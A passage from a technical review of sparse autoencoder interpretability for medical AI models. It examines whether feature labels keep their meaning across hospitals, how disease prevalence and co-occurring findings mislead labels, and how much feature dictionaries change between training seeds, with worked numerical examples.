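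To test each label, MedGemma read the description and a new text, then estimated the probability that the feature would fire on that text. The test used up to three texts on which the feature was strongly active and three on which it was inactive. It excluded every passage from the articles used to write the label, since passages from one article may share wording unrelated to the feature.

The original site affects each of these steps. The strongest examples of an abdominal fluid feature might come from patients with cirrhosis at a transplant centre, but from patients with ovarian cancer at a cancer hospital. Someone describing the examples could mistake the patients' underlying disease for part of what the feature detects. If the test inputs come from the same hospital, they will mostly show the same combination of fluid and disease, so the mistaken label can pass the test.

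Relying on the examples that activate a feature most strongly adds another bias. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports better scores for labels based on examples from the whole range of activations. Showing the labelling model more examples made little difference. The score for recognising texts that activate a feature was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60.

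### The interpretability illusion

An early warning about labels came from a study of BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, each treated here as a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the same model. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

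Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. Among questions from the website Quora, its top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

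Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, the collections occupied different regions of the embedding space, so the sentences furthest along a direction came from a different region in each collection. Second, nearby sentences tend to be alike, which makes almost any group of top sentences look coherent. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator recording 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

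The first explanation applies to hospitals too, since a classifier can often tell which hospital an embedding came from. But some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four collections, which is a small share but far above chance.

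### Later tests of SAE labels

BERT's neurons are ordinary embedding dimensions, which often mix several concepts. SAE features should be easier to label, and Bouchacourt and Brison found that they were, both on CURE and on five other collections of medical text. They wrote the labels using CURE and reused them unchanged on the other five.

The correlation between MedGemma's predictions and the features' firing was 0.44 on new CURE texts and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other collections. The labels therefore kept some of their meaning but became less reliable. Of these other collections, the labels did best on MIRIAD, which consists of research literature, as CURE does. But they did worse on NFCorpus, which also draws mostly on research literature, than on two collections of web pages and Wikipedia articles, so a similar type of text evidently doesn't ensure that labels transfer.

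Some of the errors come from MedGemma rather than the labels. When five medical experts made the same kind of prediction, their average ratings were right for 27 of 30 features. But the researchers chose those features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so typical labels would probably do worse. The collections contain published texts and online questions, not patient records from different hospitals.

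A label can be correct without describing how widely a feature responds. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so Karne could change the script without changing the words.

The test used features of the language model Gemma-3-27B whose labels described a subject, such as "diseases and conditions". In a late layer, the features failed to fire on 7.3% of English rewordings and 30.1% of Serbian versions. This comparison favours English because Karne selected features that had fired on the original English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, and there the features failed to fire on 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic.

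A manual check of some of these features found that the labels mostly fitted the features' top examples, so rereading those examples would not have revealed the failures. Something similar could happen in radiology if a feature fires on "pneumothorax" (air around the lung) but not on "PTX", the abbreviation that another hospital prefers. As Karne points out, a more general feature may fire instead, so the model hasn't necessarily lost the information.

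The feature that works best on one dataset may not work best on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. The best ones were about 80% accurate on the dataset used to find them but performed inconsistently on others. In one layer, other features worked well on some of the new datasets, but the search had not selected them. An auditor who picks the best "ascites" feature at one hospital could likewise overlook one that works better at the next.

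SAE training doesn't prevent a feature's meaning from changing between hospitals, because it rewards accurate reconstruction, not consistent meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature can appear to detect an unfamiliar concept accurately while covering only part of it. At a new hospital, an "ascites" feature might detect large collections of fluid but miss small ones.

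### When a finding becomes rarer

Suppose that an "ascites" feature fires on 80% of patients who have ascites and 2% of those who don't. These rates are the same at two hospitals, but 20% of patients have ascites at the first and 1% at the second. For 10,000 patients at each hospital, the numbers would be:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with ascites | 2,000 | 100 |
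| Firings on these patients | 1,600 | 80 |
| Patients without ascites | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Firings on these patients | 160 | 198 |
| Share of firings that are correct | 91% | 29% |

The feature hasn't changed, but its label is now misleading. An auditor who counted each time it fired at the second hospital would find 278 apparent cases of ascites, nearly three times the true number. Most would be something else, such as fluid-filled loops of bowel.

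Calculating with odds gives the same result. A firing multiplies the odds of ascites by 0.80/0.02 = 40. At the first hospital, this raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:1. At the second, it raises them from 1:99 to only about 0.4:1. For 91% of firings to be correct there, the feature would have to fire on only about eight of the 9,900 patients without ascites, instead of 198.

Whether a label test detects the problem depends on how researchers choose the cases. Suppose they take equal numbers of scans where the feature fires and scans where it doesn't, and an expert sorts them perfectly by whether they show ascites. At the first hospital, the expert's sorting agrees with the feature on 91% of the firing scans and 95% of the others, an average of 93%. At the second, it agrees on 29% and nearly 100%, an average of 64%. With a pass mark of 75%, like the one Holland and colleagues used for report labels,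 the label would pass at the first hospital and fail at the second.

If the researchers instead choose equal numbers of patients with and without ascites, the feature is right for 80% of those with it and 98% of those without. That averages 89% at both hospitals, so the label passes at both. An audit that relies on labels needs both tests, because this one shows that the feature still responds to ascites and the other shows whether a firing can be taken as a sign of ascites.

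Looking only at the strongest examples could miss the problem. If ascites activates the feature more strongly than bowel loops do, the top 20 scans at the second hospital may all show ascites. The false positives would be among the weaker activations, which is another reason to sample the full range.

In practice, the 2% rate may change as well, because it depends on what the other patients have. If fluid-filled bowel triggers the feature, false firings will be more common at a hospital that treats many bowel obstructions, even if the feature responds to each type of scan as before.

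### When two findings separate

A label can also be wrong when two findings usually occur together at the original hospital. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On a ward where most patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, people could easily label a feature "pneumothorax" when it detects the drain.

Suppose the ward supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax and 100 show a drain, with 95 showing both. A feature that fires on every drain and nothing else would look like an excellent pneumothorax detector, because it would find 95 of the 100 cases and 95% of its firings would fit the label.

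Now suppose an emergency department takes most of its X-rays before treatment. Of 1,000 images, 100 again show a pneumothorax, but only five of those also show a drain. Another 20 images show drains placed for other reasons, such as fluid around the lung. The feature fires on 25 images, only five of which fit its label, and misses 95 of the 100 pneumothorax cases. Pneumothorax is equally common in both places, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the failure.

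The label was wrong from the start, but the ward's data made the error hard to notice. Only ten of the 1,000 X-rays show a drain or a pneumothorax without the other. A random sample of 20 X-rays on which the feature fires would include, on average, just one with a drain but no pneumothorax. Researchers could find the error much faster by searching for X-rays that show only one of the two.

Holland and colleagues make a similar suggestion for Glyph, which is to compare patients on whom a feature fires with clinically similar patients on whom it does not. They had to describe some features as a combination of findings. They could not tell whether the foundation model had mixed these findings, the SAE had failed to separate them, or the findings occurred together too often in the data.

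Bouchacourt and Brison's "pandemic impact" feature may have this kind of label. It also fired on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, so it may respond to the effects of illness in general. The label may mention the pandemic because many of the feature's strongest examples did.

### What pathologists and language models have checked

Expert review can show whether a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. *Histoscope* (Hossain, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded study in which two pathologists judged panels of colorectal tissue images. They considered 82% of the panels monosemantic, meaning that each represented a single concept.

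The Histoscope software classifies a feature as monosemantic or mixed by how selectively it fires on one diagnostic class. The pathologists agreed with the software on all 50 features it classified as monosemantic. But they also considered 32 of the 38 features it classified as mixed to be monosemantic, mostly because these features represented a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnoses. A measure based on diagnoses can therefore classify a feature as mixed even when it consistently represents one tissue pattern.

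The software's ranking could also change with the patient mix, because it uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of firings that are correct. In the ascites example, that share fell from 91% to 29% even though the feature didn't change, and a ranking based on it would fall too.

The dictionary has 49,152 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, according to its model card, mnhcorp's *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*. It was trained only on one colorectal collection, SPIDER-colorectal. Hossain and colleagues evaluated the features on that same collection and did not test whether the panels would look equally consistent on slides from another laboratory.

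Language models can label many more features than pathologists can. Wesp and colleagues used a larger version of MedGemma to label 100 features from each of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3. They chose the features whose most strongly activating images showed the most consistent and specific anatomy. For each feature, they gave MedGemma five of the 20 images that activated the feature most, along with information such as scan type, body part and patient demographics.

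A separate run of MedGemma then ranked five descriptions, including the feature's own, by how well they fit the same five images. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. This shows that the descriptions fit those images, but not that they would fit others. The four wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so some were probably easy to rule out. For example, even an imprecise description of an abdominal CT would fit abdominal CT images better than a description of a brain MRI would.

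The scans came from ten institutions, and Wesp and colleagues kept three of those institutions out of training. They tested other properties of the features on images from those three, but report no separate test of the labels there. No clinicians checked the labels. The collection also excludes scans with disease, so the results are more about anatomy and scan type than about the findings a hospital would want to audit.

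### Separating a feature from its usual context

The chest drain problem is especially common in medical records, because many diagnoses regularly occur together. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whether a feature responds to a combination of diagnoses or only to one diagnosis that often occurs with another. They trained a model on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and obtained 7,712 features from two of the model's layers.

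Their method calculates how often a context should accompany a feature if the feature pays no attention to it. For a feature that fires on several diagnoses, the expected share of context $b$ is

$$Q(b) = \sum_t \pi_t\, B_t(b)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from diagnosis $t$, and $B_t(b)$ is the share of all records with that diagnosis in the cohort that also have context $b$. Suppose a feature gets 80% of its activation from cirrhosis and 20% from heart failure, and ascites accompanies 50% of the cirrhosis records and 10% of the heart failure records. The expected share of ascites is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If the observed share is 43%, there is no reason to mention ascites in the label. If it is 95%, the feature is probably selective for patients with ascites.

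One real feature fires almost entirely on acid reflux. Patients who also had gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach or upper bowel) accounted for 99.6% of its activation, compared with an expected 31.2%. Antal and colleagues edited patient records to test this link. Adding an earlier gastritis diagnosis made the feature fire in 98.4% of 128 records. In a second sample of 128, only 42 records had an earlier diagnosis to remove, and the results imply that removing it stopped the feature from firing in 41 of them.

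Edits can also show that a description is too narrow. Another feature fires mainly on asthma, and does so more than expected in April and May. When the researchers moved its asthma diagnoses to February, 74.2% still activated it, so a label such as "spring asthma" would overstate how much the season matters.

A third feature fires on diagnoses dated 1 July, probably because that date was a placeholder for an unknown day, so labelling it a sign of summer illness would be misleading. Self-reported diagnoses accounted for 98.6% of its activation. Moving these diagnoses to 15 June stopped the feature from firing, while moving others to 1 July activated it 90.6% of the time. At a hospital that records unknown dates as 1 January, those dates might never trigger the feature, and any firings could be genuine July diagnoses.

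Even features that seem to represent a single diagnosis can activate more strongly for certain patients. Antal and colleagues found 2,037 features that a simple rule about the recorded event described almost perfectly. For 17.5% of them, the rate of some accompanying diagnosis still differed from the expected rate by more than five percentage points. The rule predicts when a feature fires, but not which patients activate it most strongly.

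The expected shares come from UK Biobank, so another hospital would need to recalculate them. If gastritis accompanied 70% of reflux diagnoses there, the reflux feature's 99.6% would be much less remarkable, even though the feature still responded to gastritis. The method also accounts only for contexts that the records contain. Nerrise and colleagues adjusted for age when labeling brain-scan features, which has a similar purpose but covers only one characteristic.

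Histoscope, TRAIL-UKB and the study by Wesp and colleagues did not test their labels separately at a second site. Antal and colleagues say that only external validation can show whether their features keep their meanings in other datasets. Holland and colleagues tested report labels at other hospitals, and Zafeiriou and colleagues did so for a group of prostate tissue features.

### Labels that describe stable biology

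Some labels should transfer between hospitals better than others. A plasma cell has much the same structure wherever a patient is treated, so a feature that recognises this structure, such as Le and colleagues' plasma-cell feature, should keep its meaning if the scanner and stain don't interfere too much. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports that such cell features appeared in a model trained on pathology slides but not in one trained on natural images. This suggests that the pathology model had learned something about tissue.

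Blood cells provide similar evidence. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on 41,906 images of individual blood cells, then collected the images that activated each feature most strongly from five datasets, including one of bone marrow. As an example, they chose two features that were active on eosinophilic granules, the brightly stained grains in one type of white blood cell. Images from the other datasets that activated these features showed the same granules.

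The result is meaningful because BERT's neuron 221 failed this kind of comparison. But Dasdelen and colleagues judged the consistency by eye and do not report how often features fired on the wrong cells in each dataset. A single expert reviewed a sample of 50 features from a group with high activation, and weaker activations might have looked less consistent.

Measuring how often a feature fires in patients with and without the finding at each hospital would give better evidence. For the ascites feature, these rates were 80% and 2% at both hospitals, even though the share of correct firings fell sharply. For the chest drain feature, the share of pneumothorax cases it detected fell from 95% to 5%. The ascites feature's label is sound but needs a warning about prevalence, while the chest drain feature's label needs replacing. These rates are harder to measure for rare findings, since 1,000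 random patients would include only about ten with a finding that affects 1%.

The evidence for the finding should also come from something other than a related AI model, which was the source of the cell counts that Le and colleagues used. For plasma cells, a laboratory could apply a stain specific to them and compare the feature's activation with the stained cells. If the activation followed the stain at several hospitals and stayed the same when different scanners imaged the same slide, there would be good reason to trust the label.

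Naming a feature after the structure it detects, instead of the disease that usually accompanies it, would also help. The label "chest drain" would have remained correct in the emergency department, where "pneumothorax" did not. The Histoscope results support this approach, since many features that seemed mixed when compared with diagnoses each made sense to pathologists as a single tissue pattern.

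## Whether a dictionary trained again finds the same features

A hospital can train a dictionary on its own patients' data instead of importing one, and write new labels to replace those that no longer fit. But it can then compare its audits with another hospital's only if it knows which features in the two dictionaries correspond. It also needs to know how much dictionaries differ when they are trained on the same hospital's data. SAE training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed, and a new seed can produce a different dictionary from the same data.

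### How to compare two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers pair features by their directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

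The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each feature with exactly one partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran it twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine what activates each feature. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

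The dictionary of three findings from earlier can serve as an example. Its directions for fluid, calcification and gas lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Suppose a second dictionary has features B1, B2 and B3 at 10, 230 and 255 degrees. The similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.98 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Calcification | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.71 |
| Gas | −0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The algorithm pairs gas with B3 and calcification with B2, for a total of about 1.6, even though gas is closest to B2. Pairing gas with B2 would leave B3 for calcification and lower the total to about 1.3. With a threshold of 0.7 on these directions, two of the three features are shared. The second dictionary has two features for gas and none for calcification.

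A threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. In two dimensions, at least one of three random directions would be that close to a given feature about 58% of the time, so the two matches above are weak evidence that the features are the same.

Such coincidences almost never occur in the hundreds of dimensions of a real embedding. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives the average similarity of two random directions in 512 dimensions as about 0.035, ignoring the sign. The best of 8,192 random candidates would typically reach only about 0.17. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues made a baseline by randomly rotating one of two real dictionaries, which preserves the arrangement of its features but destroys any correspondence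 with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of features reached a similarity of 0.7.

Intermediate similarities can be misleading. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) describe a matched pair of features with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. One feature was for medical words, particularly about cancer and disease, and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

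The baseline also depends on how researchers prepare the embeddings. If all embeddings lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, unrelated features can look alike. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped a language model's embeddings into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average similarity between centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero after the researchers subtracted the average embedding.

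### How much changes with the random start

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random seed differed, yet the dictionaries shared just 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries recovered some of the missing features, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on word fragments. A convincing label therefore doesn't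 show that a second dictionary would contain the feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. They looked for each feature of one dictionary in the other 95, matching features by the similarity of their decoder directions, with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. Extending training to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

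Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing sets of unstable features had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing random sets of stable features, even though the unstable sets were four times as large to make up for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe superficial patterns, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

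This result offers limited reassurance for medicine, because the removal test measured average effects over ordinary text. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. A feature for a rare tumour would also seldom fire and add little to an average, but it could be decisive for the few patients who have the tumour.

Stability depends heavily on how many features can be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M with three seeds and up to a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if it had a match in the dictionaries from both other seeds. The stable share was 64.2% with 64 active features, 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With 256, most features hardly ever fired, which explains part of the drop, but only about 16% of the features still in use were stable.

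The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference with 5 million tokens and generally very close to it with 25 million. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features would stay the same with more training data.

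Medical dictionaries often have far less training data. Holland and colleagues trained Glyph's CT dictionary on 15,331 scans, with one embedding per scan. Scans and words aren't directly comparable, and Glyph's dictionary is smaller than those in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Still, a hospital with a few thousand scans has reason to expect noticeably different features from a second training run.

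### Whether matching features have the same effect

An auditor who switches features off, as Kim and colleagues did with their tumour detector, needs removing a match to have the same effect as removing the original. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two models of everyday images, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

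Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second dictionary with random directions.

A related calculation shows why similar directions aren't enough. Before the later layers process the change, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the features' activations agree across image patches, and $r$ is the second feature's overall strength relative to the first. If two features have a similarity of 0.7 and are active on exactly the same patches at the same strength, $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1 and the error is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. This early error correctly predicted the full test's result for at least 98.7% of the pairs in each setting, so a pair that only just counts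 as shared would probably fail. Reusing an audit's conclusions about a feature's effect requires a closer match than reusing the feature's label.

### Why a subspace can recur when its features do not

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries lie in much the same subspace. They approximated one dictionary's unstable features using the main directions spanned by another's, and this worked almost as well as using the first dictionary's own main directions.

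Different features can span the same plane, as in Gupte and colleagues' example of a rotated dictionary. Training runs can learn different features when findings often occur together. A scan with both fluid and gas needs two active entries in the dictionary of three findings, but it would need only one if the dictionary had a combined feature pointing halfway between them. One run could learn the separate features and another the combined one. The combined feature has a similarity of 0.5 to both fluid and gas, so it would match neither at a threshold of 0.7.

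To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 100 known concepts in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 concepts separate directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. New dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding concepts into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though the researchers don't claim it causes all the instability in real models.

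The subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the embedding's dimensions. Even two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so the agreement for smaller sets of main directions is stronger evidence that dictionaries find the same structure.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that features surrounded by similar ones were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seemed to leave more room for alternatives. Each feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. Stable features also tended to fire on the same tokens as their matches, with a typical correlation of 0.90, so they were not merely pointing into the same crowded region.

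These results don't necessarily conflict with the subspace explanation, since features can be confined to a subspace of several hundred dimensions without being close together. Crowding could also be useful because measuring it takes only one dictionary. A predictor that combined crowding with five other statistics had an AUC of 0.869. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.414, worse than guessing, until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, so a hospital would need to check the predictor before relying on it.

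### Evidence from heart recordings and tissue slides

The most extensive medical test of seed dependence uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) took embeddings from six ECG foundation models at five depths and trained dictionaries of five sizes, from 768 to 24,576 features, with three seeds each. They trained one full set of 450 dictionaries on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, and another on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG.

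For each pair of seeds, the benchmark takes up to 256 of the most active features from each dictionary and matches them with the Hungarian algorithm. It compares the result with 100 random pairings of the same features. It also measures how much the subspaces spanned by the two sets overlap. These are the MIMIC results, averaged over depths and dictionary sizes:

| Model | Reconstruction (R²) | Similarity of matched features | Overlap of subspaces |
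|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.955 | 0.378 | 0.702 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.958 | 0.366 | 0.718 |
| ST-MEM | 0.960 | 0.348 | 0.760 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.985 | 0.340 | 0.748 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.990 | 0.323 | 0.762 |
| CSFM | 0.979 | 0.293 | 0.778 |

The dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings very well, but their features match poorly when they are trained again. HuBERT-ECG, for example, has the best reconstruction but the second-lowest feature similarity. Training on more data didn't obviously help either. The highest score on PTB-XL, again for ECG-FM, was 0.371 above the random baseline, although PTB-XL had less than a quarter as many training recordings as MIMIC.

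Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat because the Hungarian algorithm chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Even if the 256 directions in each set were random, the best matching would give an average similarity of roughly 0.1. The measured values are clearly higher than that but far below 0.7.

The benchmark may also underestimate how many features recur, because it compares only the 256 most active features in each dictionary, about 1% of the 24,576. A feature that ranks 200th in one dictionary and 300th in the other would go unmatched, even though both contain it.

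Duan and Qiu conclude that the subspace is the more stable unit for comparing seeds. But the two columns aren't on the same scale, and the subspace score has no random baseline. By the usual definition, two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional embedding would overlap by a third. The active features probably also concentrate in the directions where the embeddings vary most, so their subspaces could overlap considerably even if the features had little in common. A fairer baseline would use random directions that vary in the same way as the embeddings.

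An auditor who knows that a subspace recurs still doesn't know which feature to call "prolonged QRS complex" (slow electrical activation of the heart's main chambers). Checking whether each new dictionary contains some feature for a given finding may be more practical. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 52 cell types in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*. They located each cell type by measuring gene activity in the same tissue sections as the images. They then sorted each dictionary's features into 3,000 groups by direction and looked for the group that corresponded most specifically to each cell type.

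The researchers trained five dictionaries for each of 11 image models. A model's average score varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation between 0.003 and 0.014. Pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and models of everyday images between 0.214 and 0.232. A comparison of whole models can therefore be reliable even if individual features change. But a stable average over many cell types doesn't guarantee that a hospital's plasma-cell feature will return, because one type can gain a good feature while another loses one.

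### Training methods meant to raise stability

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAEs in which each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of real embeddings, or in practice of cluster centres calculated from them. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. On DINOv2, it raised the average similarity of matched features from 0.542 to 0.927, with almost the same reconstruction quality as an ordinary TopK SAE.

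Brzozowski and Chung attribute this gain to the starting point. In the original experiments, every archetypal dictionary started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. They tested the two ingredients separately on images and on language, measuring the distance between runs as 1 minus the average similarity:

| Method | Start | Distance for DINOv2 | Distance for Pythia-160M |
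|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK | Same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary SAE was the most stable of the three when it had the same start. In a separate test on Pythia, archetypal and ordinary SAEs both started from random directions. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs had fallen to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for the ordinary ones. The image experiment covered only pictures of rabbits and few settings, but the comparison makes the original stability figure hard to accept as evidence that independent runs find the same features.

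Two hospitals could still deliberately start from the same dictionary and each train it further on data from its own patients. Many features would probably keep their index numbers and approximate meanings, which would make labels easier to transfer. But the hospitals couldn't treat the resulting agreement as independent confirmation of the features.

Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights in the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook applied it to TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. Among the features still in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty disabled about 90% of the dictionary. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use. If the percentages hold for that setting, the number of shared features would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional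 increase than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would achieve much of the same benefit.

Paulo and Belrose found that the older L1 penalty gives more stable features than TopK, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the second study, only 0.3% of features were unstable with L1, compared with 9.8% with TopK at a similar level of activity, but L1 gave worse reconstruction, explaining 83.3% of the variance instead of 89.2%. Brzozowski and Chung point out that another group found TopK more consistent, so the ranking may depend on the settings. If L1 is also more stable on medical data, Witte and colleagues' L1 dictionary for prostate tissue should be easier to reproduce than Glyph's TopK dictionaries.

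Gerasimov and colleagues also tried combining several runs. They pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often and trained it briefly. The result was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed the embeddings about as well. This method requires several training runs, but an SAE for a medical model is usually small enough to make that practical. Selecting for recurrence may discard features for rare findings along with those that a single run produced by chance.

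### Telling a hospital's effect from the seed's

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on identical data from Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. If two hospitals trained dictionaries on embeddings from the same foundation model and found the same overlap, they couldn't assume that differences in patients and scanners explained the other 70%.

A difference between two hospitals' dictionaries is evidence of a site effect only if it exceeds the difference between seeds at one hospital. Let $S_{AA}$ be the average share of features that two dictionaries from hospital A have in common, $S_{BB}$ the same for hospital B, and $S_{AB}$ the average share for one dictionary from each. The excess difference is

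$$E = \frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB}}{2} - S_{AB}$$

If 42% of features match within hospital A, 46% within hospital B and 41% between them, the match between hospitals is only 3 percentage points below the within-hospital average of 44%, and almost all the mismatch comes from retraining. If only 25% match between hospitals, the gap is 19 points and the site probably matters.

This comparison could overstate the effect of changing hospitals, because the two dictionaries from hospital A were trained on the same patients and the dictionary from hospital B was trained on different ones. Changing the patients might alter the features even within one hospital. Fel and colleagues report that changing just 5% or 10% of the training data affected stability about as much as changing the seed, though they give no separate figures. A better baseline would divide each hospital's patients at random into two groups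 and train a dictionary on each, with a new seed. All the groups should be the same size, since Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller group would make the features harder to match.

The comparison also needs enough seeds. With three dictionaries per hospital, there are only ten ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so the real division would show the largest excess one time in ten even if the site had no effect. With five dictionaries per hospital, there are 126 ways, and that chance falls to one in 126.

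No published study seems to have separated the effects of site and random seed on a medical feature dictionary. Duan and Qiu came close by training every dictionary with three seeds on both PTB-XL and MIMIC, but they report matches only within each collection. Matching the existing dictionaries across the two collections, after putting their embeddings on a common scale, would give a first estimate of these effects without further training.

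## Whether removing scanner features makes predictions travel better

If a dictionary put signs of disease and scanner effects in separate features, researchers could switch off the scanner features. A predictor trained on the rest would have to rely on the tissue, and might lose less accuracy at a hospital with different equipment. This would work only if the remaining features also behaved the same way at the new hospital.

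### When a rule with few features transfers

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem that supports this hope. Suppose a rule $f$ gives the right answer for every patient using at most $k$ features, and a learning method finds a rule $h$ that also uses at most $k$ features and makes no mistakes on the training patients. If the features used by $f$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution at the training hospital and the new one, then $h$ will very probably be wrong for at most a small share of patients at the new hospital. The other features can differ between the hospitals in any way.

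Only the features in $A$ determine whether the two rules agree on a patient. If these features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the rules disagree equally often at both.

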